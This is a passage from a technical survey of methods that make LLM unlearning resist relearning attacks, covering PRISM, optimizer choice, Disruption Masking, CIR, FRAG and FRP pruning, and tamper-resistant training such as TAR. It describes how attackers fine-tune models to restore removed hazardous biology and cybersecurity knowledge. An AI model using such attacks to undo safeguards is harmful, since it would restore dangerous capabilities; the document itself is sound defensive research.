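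The radius $\rho$ also mattered in PRISM. Increasing it from 0.001 to 0.1 lowered verbatim recall after the attack from 21.4 to 5.1, while the knowledge score fell only from 43.4 to 38.1. When the attacker had just 100 forget samples, verbatim recall after 100 steps was 13.3 for PRISM and 17.4 for NPO with SAM. PRISM's knowledge score was higher, at 37.5 compared with 33.6.

PRISM gave almost no protection on the news articles. Verbatim recall after 100 steps was 56.0, compared with 57.8 for NPO with a retain term and 58.3 for the original model.

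### Simpler optimizers

A developer may also get a smoother result without changing the objective. Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, kept the unlearning objectives and changed the optimizer. They ranked optimizers by how much information each uses about the slope of the loss. Sophia estimates curvature, Adam uses gradients, and sign-based methods keep only the sign of each entry in the update direction $m$:

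$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\text{sign}(m)$$

At the bottom of the ranking are zeroth-order methods, which never compute a gradient. They estimate it by moving the weights a short distance $\mu$ back and forth along $q$ random directions $u_i$ and comparing the losses:

$$\hat{\nabla}L(\theta) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{L(\theta+\mu u_i)-L(\theta-\mu u_i)}{2\mu}\,u_i$$

If the loss is 2.1 on one side and 1.9 on the other with $\mu = 0.01$, the estimated slope along that direction is 10, and the optimizer moves the weights toward the side with the lower loss. On average, this estimate equals the gradient of a smoothed loss, $\mathbb{E}_u[L(\theta+\mu u)]$, up to a constant factor, so a zeroth-order optimizer automatically performs a version of random smoothing.

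Lang and colleagues propose that an optimizer with noisy updates ends up at weights that tolerate noise. This has some support for zeroth-order methods, which minimize a smoothed version of the loss. For sign-based methods, they argue that rounding removes noise by mapping perturbed weights to the same discrete values. But the sign function rounds the updates, not the weights, so it can't correct a later change to the weights.

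The evidence for sign-based methods also comes mostly from rounding the model's weights to 4 bits after unlearning. With NPO on the MUSE books, rounding raised verbatim recall from 0 to 48.5 for Adam, 30.7 for the sign-based version of Adam and 15.6 for signSGD, which takes the sign of the gradient directly. With SAM, recall rose to 30.0. After 100 steps of relearning, the sign-based methods beat Adam only occasionally.

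Zeroth-order optimization resisted relearning better, with the lowest verbatim recall and knowledge scores after 100 steps for both GradDiff and NPO. But it was worse at unlearning. On the books, it left verbatim recall at 20.7 before any attack. On TOFU, the model still gave the answers it was meant to forget an average probability of 30.4 percent, compared with 0 for Adam and 14.8 for a retrained model.

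To get both benefits, Lang and colleagues alternate between the two, typically taking 20 steps of Adam and then 20 zeroth-order steps, and finish with a zeroth-order round. With NPO on TOFU, this hybrid lowered the probability of the forgotten answers to 0 and kept utility at 61.5, compared with 53.2 for Adam and 61.3 for the retrained model. On the books, with both GradDiff and NPO, the hybrid resisted relearning better than Adam or SAM. It also resisted better than they did on WMDP, where the attacker fine-tuned on 40 forget samples for several epochs, although pure zeroth-order optimization did better than the hybrid in the longer attacks. Unlearning the books with NPO took 21.9 minutes with the hybrid, 18.9 with Adam and 35.9 with SAM.

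They also averaged the weights of two unlearned models in varying proportions. The scores stayed stable at every proportion when one model was trained with Adam and the other with a sign-based method, but not when the other was trained with the zeroth-order method. This suggests that Adam and the zeroth-order method had reached separate low regions of the unlearning objective. The result fits the idea that zeroth-order training finds a different kind of solution, but it doesn't explain why that solution should be harder to undo.

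The zeroth-order and hybrid methods may simply have moved the weights further than Adam did. In the books experiments, Lang and colleagues ran Adam for one epoch with learning rates up to $10^{-5}$, but ran the other methods for 1,000 steps with learning rates up to $5\times10^{-5}$. They mention earlier work in which a higher learning rate alone made unlearning more robust to rounding. A fair test would move the weights the same distance from their original values with every optimizer, or at least report that distance.

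Damage to the model could also explain some of the resistance. The original model averaged 53.3 on three general benchmarks. After RMU on WMDP, the average was 53.4 with Adam, 48.9 with the hybrid and 41.5 with the zeroth-order method. But damage can't be the whole explanation, because with NPO the zeroth-order method kept the most general ability, averaging 41.1 compared with 35.9 for the hybrid and 33.1 for Adam.

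## Choosing which weights the unlearning update may change

PRISM resisted relearning better partly because it removed the component of each update that lay along the retain gradient. Several other methods filter the unlearning update to avoid changing weights, or combinations of weights, that the model needs for other things. This filtering is meant to protect utility, but it may also slow relearning. If unlearning damages something the model uses for both forget data and ordinary text, such as the general vocabulary of biology, fine-tuning on almost any related text will repair it, and the forgotten answers may come back too.

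### Projecting out the retain gradient

Let $g_u$ be the gradient of the unlearning objective, so ordinary unlearning takes the step $-\eta g_u$. Orthogonal projection, the filter PRISM uses, subtracts $\frac{g_u\cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$ from $g_u$, where $g_r$ is the retain gradient.

Suppose a model has two weights, with $g_u = (1,-2)$ and $g_r = (1,1)$. The inner product is $-1$, so an ordinary step raises the retain loss by $\eta$ to first order. The projected gradient is

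$$(1,-2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1,1) = (1.5,-1.5).$$

The projected step leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order and lowers the unlearning objective by $4.5\eta$, only 10 percent less than the $5\eta$ from the unprojected step.

The guarantee covers only the average retain loss on the batch that supplied $g_r$, so the loss on individual examples in that batch can still rise. Projection also ignores curvature. With $\eta = 0.1$, it avoids a rise of 0.1 in the example above, but if the retain loss has a curvature of 10 along the projected step, the second-order term still raises the loss by about 0.23. This is a serious limitation for a well-trained model, because its retain gradient is already small, which leaves projection little to remove, and most of the damage comes from curvature.

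A projected update is perpendicular to the first step of fine-tuning on the same retain data, so that step neither reverses nor extends the unlearning. Later steps follow new gradients, and the constraint doesn't affect an attacker who has forget data.

In PRISM, utility was much higher with projection. On the MUSE books, Yan and colleagues measured a utility of 49.6 after unlearning with projection and 32.6 without it. After 50 steps of relearning, utility was 46.6 with projection but had collapsed to 1.3 without it. Projecting once per step therefore changed how the model responded to fine-tuning, although the collapse was temporary and both models scored around 60 after 100 steps.

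### Disruption Masking

Projection allows an update to harm the retain loss through one weight if it helps through another. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, apply a stricter rule, which they call Disruption Masking. They update a weight only if the unlearning gradient and the retain gradient have the same sign there:

$$g_i^{\text{masked}} = \begin{cases} g_{u,i} & \text{if } \text{sign}(g_{u,i}) = \text{sign}(g_{r,i})\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

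The table applies both rules to a model with four weights.

| Weight | $g_u$ | $g_r$ | Product | After masking | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.31 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.06 | −0.3 | −0.39 |

The products add up to $-0.14$, so an unfiltered step raises the retain loss by $0.14\eta$. Masking freezes weights 2 and 3, and the step then lowers the retain loss by $0.12\eta$. But masking keeps only 61 percent of the first-order unlearning progress, compared with 91 percent for projection.

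Masking has the advantage that it doesn't depend on cancellation between weights. The projected update still moves weight 2 in the harmful direction and relies on the changes to weights 1 and 4 to compensate. If an optimizer such as Adam then rescales each weight's update separately, those changes may no longer compensate. A masked update remains harmless to first order under any such rescaling.

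With gradient ascent, $g_u$ is the forget gradient with its sign reversed, so the masked update changes only weights where the forget and retain gradients have opposite signs. Relearning through those weights would raise the retain loss to first order. Other methods use this effect to deter relearning.

Signs from a single batch are noisy. Sondej and colleagues therefore take them from a running average of retain gradients,

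$$\bar{g}_r \leftarrow \mu\,\bar{g}_r + (1-\mu)\,g_r,$$

which needs no extra memory because it replaces the stored retain gradient. In their experiments the signs agreed for about half the weights. They also tried ranking weights by how disruptive they were and letting an automatic search choose how many to change. The search settled on roughly half as well, so they kept the simpler rule.

### Normalization, and what did not work

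MUDMAN combines the mask with two other components. It computes the unlearning gradient on a copy of the model that it keeps fine-tuning on forget data, as a simulated relearner. It also divides that gradient by its length over all trained weights:

$$\hat{g}_u = \frac{g_u}{\lVert g_u\rVert}$$

Sondej and colleagues noticed that the unlearning gradient shrank late in training, which stalled progress. Normalization gives the gradient the same length at every step, before the mask removes part of it. Combined with NPO, normalization would cancel much of NPO's deliberate damping, but MUDMAN uses cross-entropy or entropy objectives, which don't include the damping factor.

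One experiment tested normalization on Pythia-14M, a model with only 14 million weights, using Python code as the forget set. After 600 unlearning passes and 300 relearning passes, the forget loss was 8.51 with normalization and 4.80 without it. Normalizing after the mask gave 7.60, and normalizing each part of the model separately gave 7.61. The standard errors for the three normalized versions were about 0.5, so their order is uncertain, but all three clearly beat the version without normalization. An automatic search tuned each version's settings, including the learning rate, so larger steps alone don't explain the gain.

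In ablations on three models with up to about a billion weights, the mask accounted for most of MUDMAN's lead over TAR, an earlier method that also trains against a simulated relearner. Removing normalization or the simulated relearner usually hurt results too, but not in every setting. Sondej and colleagues put the overall lead at 40 percent, but their comparison used a modified version of TAR, rewritten to fit their own training loop and without its first stage.

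The search also chose each method's settings by how well the model withstood the same relearning procedure used for the final scores. The results therefore show that masking helps against one known attack, but not how well it would work against an attacker who tunes the learning rate in response.

Sondej and colleagues tried and dropped many ideas, mostly on Pythia-14M. Three were meant to shrink the relearning gradient directly: silencing the activations that enter a layer, making a neuron's outgoing weights perpendicular to the backpropagated gradient, and adjusting a layer's weights so that less gradient passes through it. All three did worse than ordinary gradient-based unlearning. This is some evidence against shrinking the forget gradient directly, although the model was tiny and they tested most components in isolation, often without the simulated relearner.

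Protecting every weight to which the retain loss was sensitive, whatever the sign of its gradient, worked less well than the sign rule. Averaging the unlearning gradient over many batches did not help, although averaging the retain gradient did. Accurately identifying the weights that are important for the retain data seems to matter more than accurately identifying those that hold the unwanted knowledge.

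Restricting the update to certain layers also helped. Updating only the first matrix of each feedforward block, or the gate matrix in models that have one, worked best. Sondej and colleagues think this is because only these matrices can switch a neuron off and so stop its gradients, which is also how gradient sealing works.

### Collapse of Irrelevant Representations

How well a mask works depends on how accurately it estimates which weight changes will do damage. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) examines this by comparing the weight updates for simple facts in Llama-3.2-1B. A model can make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is" by losing the fact, the meaning of "capital", or the habit of following "is" with an answer. The update for Madrid as the capital of Spain had 84 percent of the maximum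 possible cosine with the update for Paris, compared with 54 percent for the Paris fact in German and about 10 percent for unrelated facts about salt or diamond. Unlearning the French capital in English would therefore disturb the model's knowledge of the Spanish capital more than its knowledge of the French capital in German.

They then used a third fact, that Rome is the capital of Italy, to predict which weight changes would harm the fact about Spain. When they masked individual weights, the damage to the fact about Spain was 33 percent as large as the effect on a paraphrase of the fact about France. Masking whole rows and columns of the weight matrix reduced this to 5 percent.

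Rows and columns work better because of how a layer's gradient is built. If a linear layer receives the activations $a$ and the gradient arriving at its output is $g$, one token changes its weight matrix by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,g\,a^\top.$$

For any other input $x$, the layer's output then changes by

$$\Delta W\,x = -\eta\,(a\cdot x)\,g.$$

The damage to the output for $x$ is proportional to the inner product $a\cdot x$. Suppose the forget activations are $a = (10,1,0)$ and the activations for a harmless fact are $x = (10,0,1)$. The first entry represents something they share, such as being in the middle of a sentence about capitals. Then $a\cdot x = 100$ and $a\cdot a = 101$, so the update changes the harmless output 99 percent as much as the forget output. If the developer sets the first entry of $a$ to zero before computing the update, the products become 0 and 1. The harmless output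 no longer changes, and the developer can take a larger step to make up for the weaker effect on the forget output.

In a real network, one entry usually contributes to many features, so simply deleting entries is too crude. CIR removes common directions instead. Let $m$ be the mean activation and $v_1,\dots,v_k$ the leading principal components, the directions along which activations vary most around that mean. CIR computes

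$$a' = a - \frac{a\cdot m}{\lVert m\rVert^2}\,m, \qquad a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(a'\cdot v_i)\,v_i.$$

The method treats the gradients $g$ in the same way and forms the update from the two filtered vectors. Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients, though anything between 12 and 48 worked about equally well. They compute the components on the forget set itself and recompute them after every pass. The update therefore excludes whatever all the forget sentences have in common, including much of what makes them biology sentences, and keeps the parts specific to each fact.

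CIR works with any unlearning objective. Sondej and Yang pair it with one that they call MLP breaking, where MLP means the feedforward block. If $o$ is the block's present output and $o_{\text{ref}}$ its output in the original model, the loss for a token is

$$L_{\text{MLP}} = \frac{\text{ReLU}(o\cdot o_{\text{ref}})}{N^2},$$

where $N$ is the average length of the original outputs. The loss reaches zero when the new output is perpendicular to the old one. An earlier method, Circuit Breakers, minimizes a cosine instead, which a model can also reduce by adding a large vector in some unrelated direction. In their tests, the inner product achieved the same unlearning with less disruption.

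CIR was tested by unlearning selected WMDP facts from Llama-3.1-8B, stopping once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1 percent. The attack then fine-tuned the model on four fifths of the facts for up to 100 epochs, and accuracy was measured on the rest. CIR reduced accuracy after the attack 80 times as much as the better of Circuit Breakers and GradDiff on biology, and 30 times as much on cybersecurity, even though those methods were allowed a 3 percent rise in loss. These ratios exaggerate CIR's advantage because they divide by the other methods' lasting reduction, which was close to zero. Unlearning 112 biology facts took 251 seconds on one GPU, or about 2 seconds per fact.

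Retain data still made a difference. Without it, accuracy after the attack was 51 percent on biology and 41 percent on cybersecurity, well above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

Sondej and Yang found that, across 50 unlearning runs, fine-tuning did not reverse the drop in accuracy that occurred before the retain loss had risen by 0.1 percent, but could usually reverse later drops. They suggest that this explains why Deeb and Roger, who allowed a 5 percent rise, found almost no robustness. The pattern fits the idea that fine-tuning repairs shared features. But Sondej and Yang chose the 0.1 percent threshold by trial and error, as the highest value at which the pattern held, so it may not apply to other models or forget sets.

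The forget set also suits CIR. It contains three short sentences per fact, written by GPT-4.1 with almost no unnecessary text, and adding more sentences made unlearning worse. Existing collections of hazardous text, by contrast, are mostly harmless prose around a few dangerous details. CIR would need a different filter to unlearn a tendency such as deceptiveness, because the features behind it may be common across training text, and the current filter would remove them as irrelevant.

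### Dominant and minor components

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* offers a mathematical account of why avoiding common directions should help. Let $\sigma_k^2$ be the variance of the activations along principal component $v_k$. Its first theorem says that ordinary unlearning changes the activations along $v_k$ by an amount whose average square is proportional to $\sigma_k^2$, apart from noise. The second gives the fraction of that change that relearning reverses in $T$ steps:

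$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. Reversing a fixed fraction therefore takes a number of steps on the order of $1/\sigma_k^2$. If $c\sigma_k^2 = 0.1$, relearning reverses 90 percent of the change in 23 steps. Along a component with a hundredth of the variance, the same 23 steps reverse only about 2 percent, and reaching 90 percent takes about 2,300.

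Measurements on Llama-3.1-8B are broadly consistent with this. A few dominant components account for most of the variance, unlearning changes the activations mostly along them, and relearning often reverses more than 90 percent of those changes. Recovery is much weaker along minor components. The same pattern held for several unlearning objectives and for training with LoRA.

The proof uses a linearized network, which is a strong simplification because a weight update moves the activations of every input by about the same amount, equally in all directions. For gradient ascent, the proof also requires small prediction errors, on the grounds that the model already fits the forget data. The second theorem reuses that result for relearning, but relearning starts from a model that gets the forgotten answers wrong, so its errors are large. The $1/\sigma^2$ law is therefore better read as a scaling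 argument than as a guarantee for real attacks.

The appendix gives a simpler argument, which applies to CIR and starts from curvature. Near the original weights, it approximates the relearning loss as a quadratic bowl. For a linear layer, the curvature along one combination of activation and gradient directions is roughly $\alpha_i\beta_j$, where $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_j$ are the average squares of the attacker's activations and gradients along those directions. After $T$ steps of gradient descent, the fraction of an unlearning change that survives is

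$$(1-\eta\,\alpha_i\beta_j)^T.$$

After 20 steps, 12 percent remains if $\eta\alpha_i\beta_j = 0.1$, and 98 percent remains if it is 0.001. CIR removes the largest $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_j$ from the update if the common directions on the forget set match those on the attacker's data.

Low curvature also means that moving the weights along a direction hardly affects the attacker's loss, so training on other facts does little to restore what is specific to the held-out ones. An attacker who has the held-out facts activates exactly those directions and gets a gradient along them. Tests with held-out facts are therefore good evidence of removal, but weak evidence of how hard it is to reteach the knowledge from published papers.

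The proposed method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the mean and the leading components from activations before computing the unlearning loss, so the loss depends only on what remains. CIR instead filters the update, so a developer can use the two together. The table shows percent accuracy on held-out WMDP facts for Llama-3.1-8B, with the MMLU scores from the cybersecurity runs.

| Method | MMLU | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, relearned | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned |
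|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – | 64.0 | – |
| MLP breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP breaking with MCU | 60.4 | 26.0 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP breaking with CIR and SAM | 65.3 | 26.2 | 28.5 | 25.9 | 31.4 |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| RMU with CIR | 64.1 | 28.0 | 50.5 | 27.9 | 47.6 |
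| RMU with CIR and MCU | 64.7 | 31.7 | 43.3 | 32.2 | 39.5 |

CIR made the biggest difference in this test by a separate group, which supports Sondej and Yang's main claim. Adding CIR to MLP breaking kept 29 points of biology knowledge from returning and barely changed MMLU. The choice of objective also mattered. With CIR, much more knowledge returned after RMU than after MLP breaking.

By itself, MCU gained only 1 to 4 points with MLP breaking, which fits poorly with the theory behind it. If relearning is fast because unlearning acts on dominant components, moving the unlearning to minor components should have helped more. Adding MCU to CIR gained another 3 to 8 points. SAM gained as much or more on cybersecurity, where CIR with SAM had the best result in the table.

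A control experiment supports removing the top-ranked components. With CIR in place, removing the top 32 from the loss lowered cybersecurity accuracy after relearning to 31.6 percent. Removing 32 random directions instead gave 37.6 percent, and removing 32 components from the middle of the ranking gave 36.9, both close to CIR alone. Leaving the mean in place made unlearning less robust on biology, where accuracy after relearning rose to 35.4 percent, compared with 29.7 for CIR alone.

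The paper emphasizes the rise in accuracy during relearning, which exaggerates MCU's advantage. CIR alone left cybersecurity accuracy at 20.2 percent, below chance, so the model must still have contained enough of the knowledge to avoid some right answers, and part of the later rise only returned accuracy to chance. A fairer comparison matched the two versions on accuracy before relearning. Accuracy after relearning was then 32.6 percent with MCU and 38.9 percent without it on cybersecurity, and 25.4 percent with MCU and 29.6 percent without it on biology. One fifth of the questions is only about 41 in cybersecurity and 29 in biology, so differences of a few points remain uncertain.

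They also repeated the test with the historical dates that Deeb and Roger used. RMU returned to 64.3 percent, close to the original 68.4, whereas MLP breaking with CIR reached 39.4, and adding MCU lowered this to 30.9. Earlier methods had largely failed on these facts, so this is some of the better evidence that filtering the update can remove knowledge.

### Distance moved or weights chosen

A developer would like to predict resistance to relearning without running attacks. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, propose a simple measure. In their image classifiers, accuracy on the forget set rose from about 50 to nearly 100 percent after fine-tuning on retain data alone. They found that resistance depended on how far unlearning had moved the weights, measured as the distance

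$$\lVert\theta_u - \theta_0\rVert,$$

where $\theta_u$ is the unlearned model and $\theta_0$, here, is the original one. If unlearning barely moves the weights, the original solution is close by and fine-tuning can easily find its way back.

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen and colleagues argue that which weights change matters more than how far they move. They added random noise to every feedforward weight of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, which moved it about as far from the original as their own unlearning method did. Yet its accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3 to 56.2 percent. A measure based only on distance would rate this model as highly resistant to relearning, although it had forgotten almost nothing.

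Their alternative, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), starts with an importance score for each weight. For a weight $W_{ij}$ that receives input $j$, let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the typical sizes of that input on forget and retain data, and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The two scores are

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r+\epsilon}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f+\epsilon}.$$

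If $D$ contains the squared change in each weight, then

$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F,D) - \cos(R,D).$$

For example, one of two equal-sized weights might have an input four times as large on forget data as on retain data, and the other the reverse. Changing only the first weight gives a FRAG of about 0.94, changing only the second gives $-0.94$, and changing both equally gives 0. The distance can be the same in all three cases.

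FRAG relies on the argument that a weight gets little gradient from text that hardly activates its input $x_j$. If $x_j$ is 4 on forget text and 0.01 on retain text, the same backpropagated signal gives a gradient 400 times smaller when the attacker trains on retain text. If the attacker trains on forget text, the input is 4 again and this protection disappears. Adam also weakens the argument, because it can turn a consistently small gradient into a normal-sized step. Under Adam, the weight would stay fixed, apart from weight decay, only if its input were exactly zero on all the attacker's data.

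Chen and colleagues tested how well FRAG and distance predicted the rise in extraction strength when 30 models unlearned on TOFU were each fine-tuned on forget and retain data together. The rank correlation with that rise was $-0.78$ for FRAG and $-0.36$ for distance, where $-1$ would be a perfect prediction. Without the six models made by their own FRAG-inspired method, the correlations were $-0.74$ and $-0.10$.

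The correlations for FRAG need checking, because the scores that the paper lists for individual models don't reproduce them, although they do reproduce the correlations for distance. On the 1B model, the paper reports $-0.92$ for FRAG, but the listed scores give about $-0.63$, not far from the $-0.56$ for distance. Rounding creates too few ties in the list to explain the difference. FRAG also separates gradient-based unlearning from pruning more than it ranks models within either group. It gives gradient-based unlearning scores below 0.0002 and pruning much higher ones, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it distinguishes only coarsely among the gradient-based methods.

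Siddiqui and colleagues also looked for a bump in the loss along the straight line between the original and unlearned weights. Chen and colleagues found no bump for any of 42 language models, including those that resisted relearning best, so this measure couldn't distinguish more resistant models from less resistant ones. But they didn't test an unlearning method designed to increase distance. Their results show that a large distance isn't sufficient for resistance, but don't settle whether it helps when the update changes the right weights.

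More direct evidence comes from the method they built on the same idea, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP). For each output of a feedforward layer, FRP ranks the incoming weights by

$$S_{ij} = \text{rank}(F_{ij}) - \beta\,\text{rank}(R_{ij}) + \lambda\,\text{rank}(|W_{ij}|)$$

and sets the highest-ranked ones, typically 3 percent, to zero. The constants $\beta$ and $\lambda$ control how strongly it spares weights important for retain data and favors large weights. An older pruning method that removes whole neurons provides a comparison at nearly equal distance. With distances of 120 and 123, extraction strength rose by 0.144 for the older method and 0.049 for FRP. FRP had also damaged the model more, with a utility of 0.366 compared with 0.499.

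Averaged over the TOFU forget sets on the 1B model, an attacker using retain data raised extraction strength by 0.024 after FRP and 0.307 after RMU. The increases were 0.015 and 0.315 with forget data, and 0.049 and 0.637 with both. FRP therefore kept much of its advantage even when the attacker had forget data, which the argument about inactive inputs doesn't explain. Setting a weight to zero may destroy information that the small changes made by gradient-based unlearning leave intact.

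FRP reduces utility substantially. On the 1B model, utility fell to 0.384, compared with 0.596 for a model retrained without the forget set. A gentler setting kept utility at 0.494, but extraction strength rose by 0.102 under the strongest attack. On the Qwen model, FRP lowered cybersecurity accuracy from 58.3 to 42.9 percent, and accuracy was 41.7 percent after fine-tuning on retain data, but MMLU also dropped from 78.8 to 66.8. RMU kept MMLU at 78.2, but its cybersecurity accuracy returned to 55.2 percent.

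Damage alone doesn't explain FRP's resistance. When Chen and colleagues adjusted RMU and FRP to reach similar utility on TOFU, extraction strength rose 1.9 to 4.9 times as much for RMU as for FRP. Longer fine-tuning narrowed the gap. On the largest forget set, ten epochs of fine-tuning on forget and retain data brought extraction strength to 0.752 for FRP, 0.820 for NPO and 0.999 for RMU. The retrained model, which had never seen the facts, reached only 0.365 under the same attack, so the pruned FRP model still relearned them much faster.

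## Unlearning against simulated relearning

Most of the methods described so far use relearning only as a final test. A developer can also simulate it during unlearning by fine-tuning a copy of the model on forget data, measuring how much knowledge returns, and updating the original so that the next copy recovers less. The idea comes from meta-learning, which optimizes a model's starting weights for performance after further training. Its best-known method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), searches for weights from which a few steps of fine-tuning work well. In unlearning, the goal is instead to find weights from which fine-tuning on forget data restores little knowledge.

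### The nested objective

Let the copy start at the original weights and take $K$ relearning steps with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta'_0 = \theta, \qquad \theta'_{k+1} = \theta'_k - \eta\,g_f(\theta'_k)$$

The developer wants the forget loss to be high at the end of this run, not just at the start:

$$\min_\theta\; -L_f(\theta'_K) + \alpha\,L_r(\theta)$$

The final weights $\theta'_K$ depend on $\theta$, so one optimization sits inside another. With $K = 0$ there is no relearning and the objective is GradDiff. In pseudocode:

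```
repeat N times:
    copy <- theta
    for k = 1 to K:
        copy <- copy - eta * (gradient of forget loss at copy)
    G <- gradient, with respect to theta, of -(forget loss at copy)
    R <- gradient of retain loss at theta
    theta <- theta - eta_outer * (G + alpha * R)
```

The inner loop simulates the attacker, and the last line updates the model that the developer will release.

For a single inner step, the expansion of the forget loss gives

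$$-L_f(\theta - \eta g_f) \approx -L_f(\theta) + \eta\,\lVert g_f\rVert^2.$$

To first order, maximizing the forget loss after one relearning step means raising the forget loss while penalizing the squared norm of its gradient. This is the gradient norm penalty again, with its strength $\lambda$ equal to the attacker's learning rate.

### What longer inner runs add

If $\eta$ is small enough, $K$ steps have about the same effect as one step $K$ times as long, unless the gradient changes along the way, as it does near a saddle point. Suppose the two-weight model with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$ starts at $(0.001, 0.001)$ and trains with $\eta = 0.1$. After one step the loss is still 0.500 to three decimal places, so a developer who simulates one step would conclude that the model resists relearning. After 64 steps both weights have grown to about 0.41 and the loss has fallen to 0.35.

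Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, tested the effect of $K$ on BERT-tiny. They trained it to recognize professions from short biographies and to resist later fine-tuning to identify the subject's gender. They replaced the pronouns with "they" and "their" because otherwise even a randomly initialized model learned to identify gender from ten examples. Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring, also trains the simulated attacker's learning rate and output layer to make the attack as strong as possible.

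A version of the method with no simulated relearning steps had no apparent effect on later fine-tuning. With 16 simulated steps, the attacker did about as well as someone starting from random weights, even though real attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps. The attacker could also try 50 combinations of learning rate, batch size, number of steps and frozen layers, and keep the best. The test was demanding, but it used a two-way classification task and a tiny model.

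### Applying the copy's gradient to the original

The expensive line in the pseudocode is the one that computes $G$. By the chain rule, after one inner step,

$$\nabla_\theta L_f(\theta'_1) = (I - \eta H)\,g_f(\theta'_1),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the forget loss at $\theta$ and $I$ the identity matrix. Each further inner step contributes another factor of this kind. Computing them exactly means differentiating backwards through the whole relearning run, which takes far too much memory for a model with billions of weights.

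The usual shortcut replaces every factor with $I$, so the developer computes the gradient at the relearned copy and applies it directly to the original weights. For one inner step, this drops the second-order term $-\eta H g_f(\theta'_1)$.

Some of the curvature survives, because the copy's gradient already differs from the original's:

$$g_f(\theta'_1) \approx g_f - \eta H g_f$$

The exact gradient is approximately $g_f - 2\eta H g_f$. The norm penalty $\eta\lVert g_f\rVert^2$ has gradient $2\eta H g_f$, so the shortcut keeps half of the penalty, to first order. When the suppression term is gradient ascent, SAM's update is the shortcut for a single relearning step of fixed length $\rho$.

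At larger learning rates the approximations come apart. Suppose the forget loss is quadratic, with curvature $h$ along its gradient. Each method then pushes the original weights along $g_f$ by a different multiple:

| $\eta h$ | Norm penalty, $1-2\eta h$ | Exact nested objective, $(1-\eta h)^2$ | Shortcut, $1-\eta h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | −2.00 | 0.25 | −0.50 |

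A negative number means that the update restores the knowledge. The exact objective never produces one here, but the shortcut does when a step carries the copy past the minimum. Such a step can still count as a successful attack, since one with $\eta h = 1.5$ removes three quarters of the loss.

In longer runs, the problem is instead that the forget gradient at the copy shrinks. After $K$ steps the shortcut's multiple is $(1-\eta h)^K$, which is about 0.001 for $\eta h = 0.1$ and $K = 64$. The better the simulated attack works, the smaller this gradient is and the weaker the developer's training signal. Held-out data and an outer loss different from the attacker's both help, because the inner run then doesn't directly minimize the loss that the developer differentiates.

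Sondej and colleagues cite early MAML experiments in which second derivatives brought no improvement over the first-order approximation, which omits them. But those experiments looked for weights that learn quickly, and second derivatives might matter more when the aim is to find a plateau where relearning is slow.

### Tampering Attack Resistance

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) extended simulated relearning to modern text-generating models. Its method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), has two stages. The first trains the model to map each token of forget text to a fixed random vector inside the network. This stage resembles RMU and isn't meant to survive fine-tuning. The second runs the nested loop for 750 outer steps, using the first-order shortcut.

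For biology, each outer step draws one of six simulated attacks. All six fine-tune every weight with AdamW for 64 steps at a batch size of 64. They differ in learning rate, either $2\times10^{-5}$ or $4\times10^{-5}$, and in training data: biology passages from a large web corpus, synthetic biology dialogues, or retain data followed by biology passages. The outer loss uses a fifth of the forget data, which the simulated attacks never train on.

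Henderson and colleagues had reversed the sign of the attacker's loss. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this could make training diverge, since cross-entropy has no upper limit. Even with a cap on the loss, the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few inner steps, but the loss then fell quickly and stayed low. One would expect this if the outer gradient is strong early in the run and weak once the attack has succeeded, although Tamirisa and colleagues don't offer this explanation.

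They therefore maximized the entropy of the copy's predictions instead:

$$L_{\text{out}}(\theta') = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\Big[-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big]$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$. Entropy is highest when the model gives every token the same probability. For Llama 3, which has 128,256 tokens, the maximum is about 11.76, and the prediction loss is then also 11.76 whatever the correct token is. By the end of training, entropy was high at every step of the simulated attack. The stated aim is to keep the attacker's loss flat at a high value, rather than only raise its starting point.

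When a model's predictions are uniform, the gradient on the correct token's logit is still close to its maximum, so uniform predictions alone do not flatten the loss. Any resistance to relearning must come from changes deeper in the network. The simulated relearning run encourages these changes by revealing weights from which the network relearns quickly.

The retain term combines the usual prediction loss with a penalty on changes to the model's activations:

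$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[L_{\text{LM}}(\theta,x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x)\rVert_2^2\big]$$

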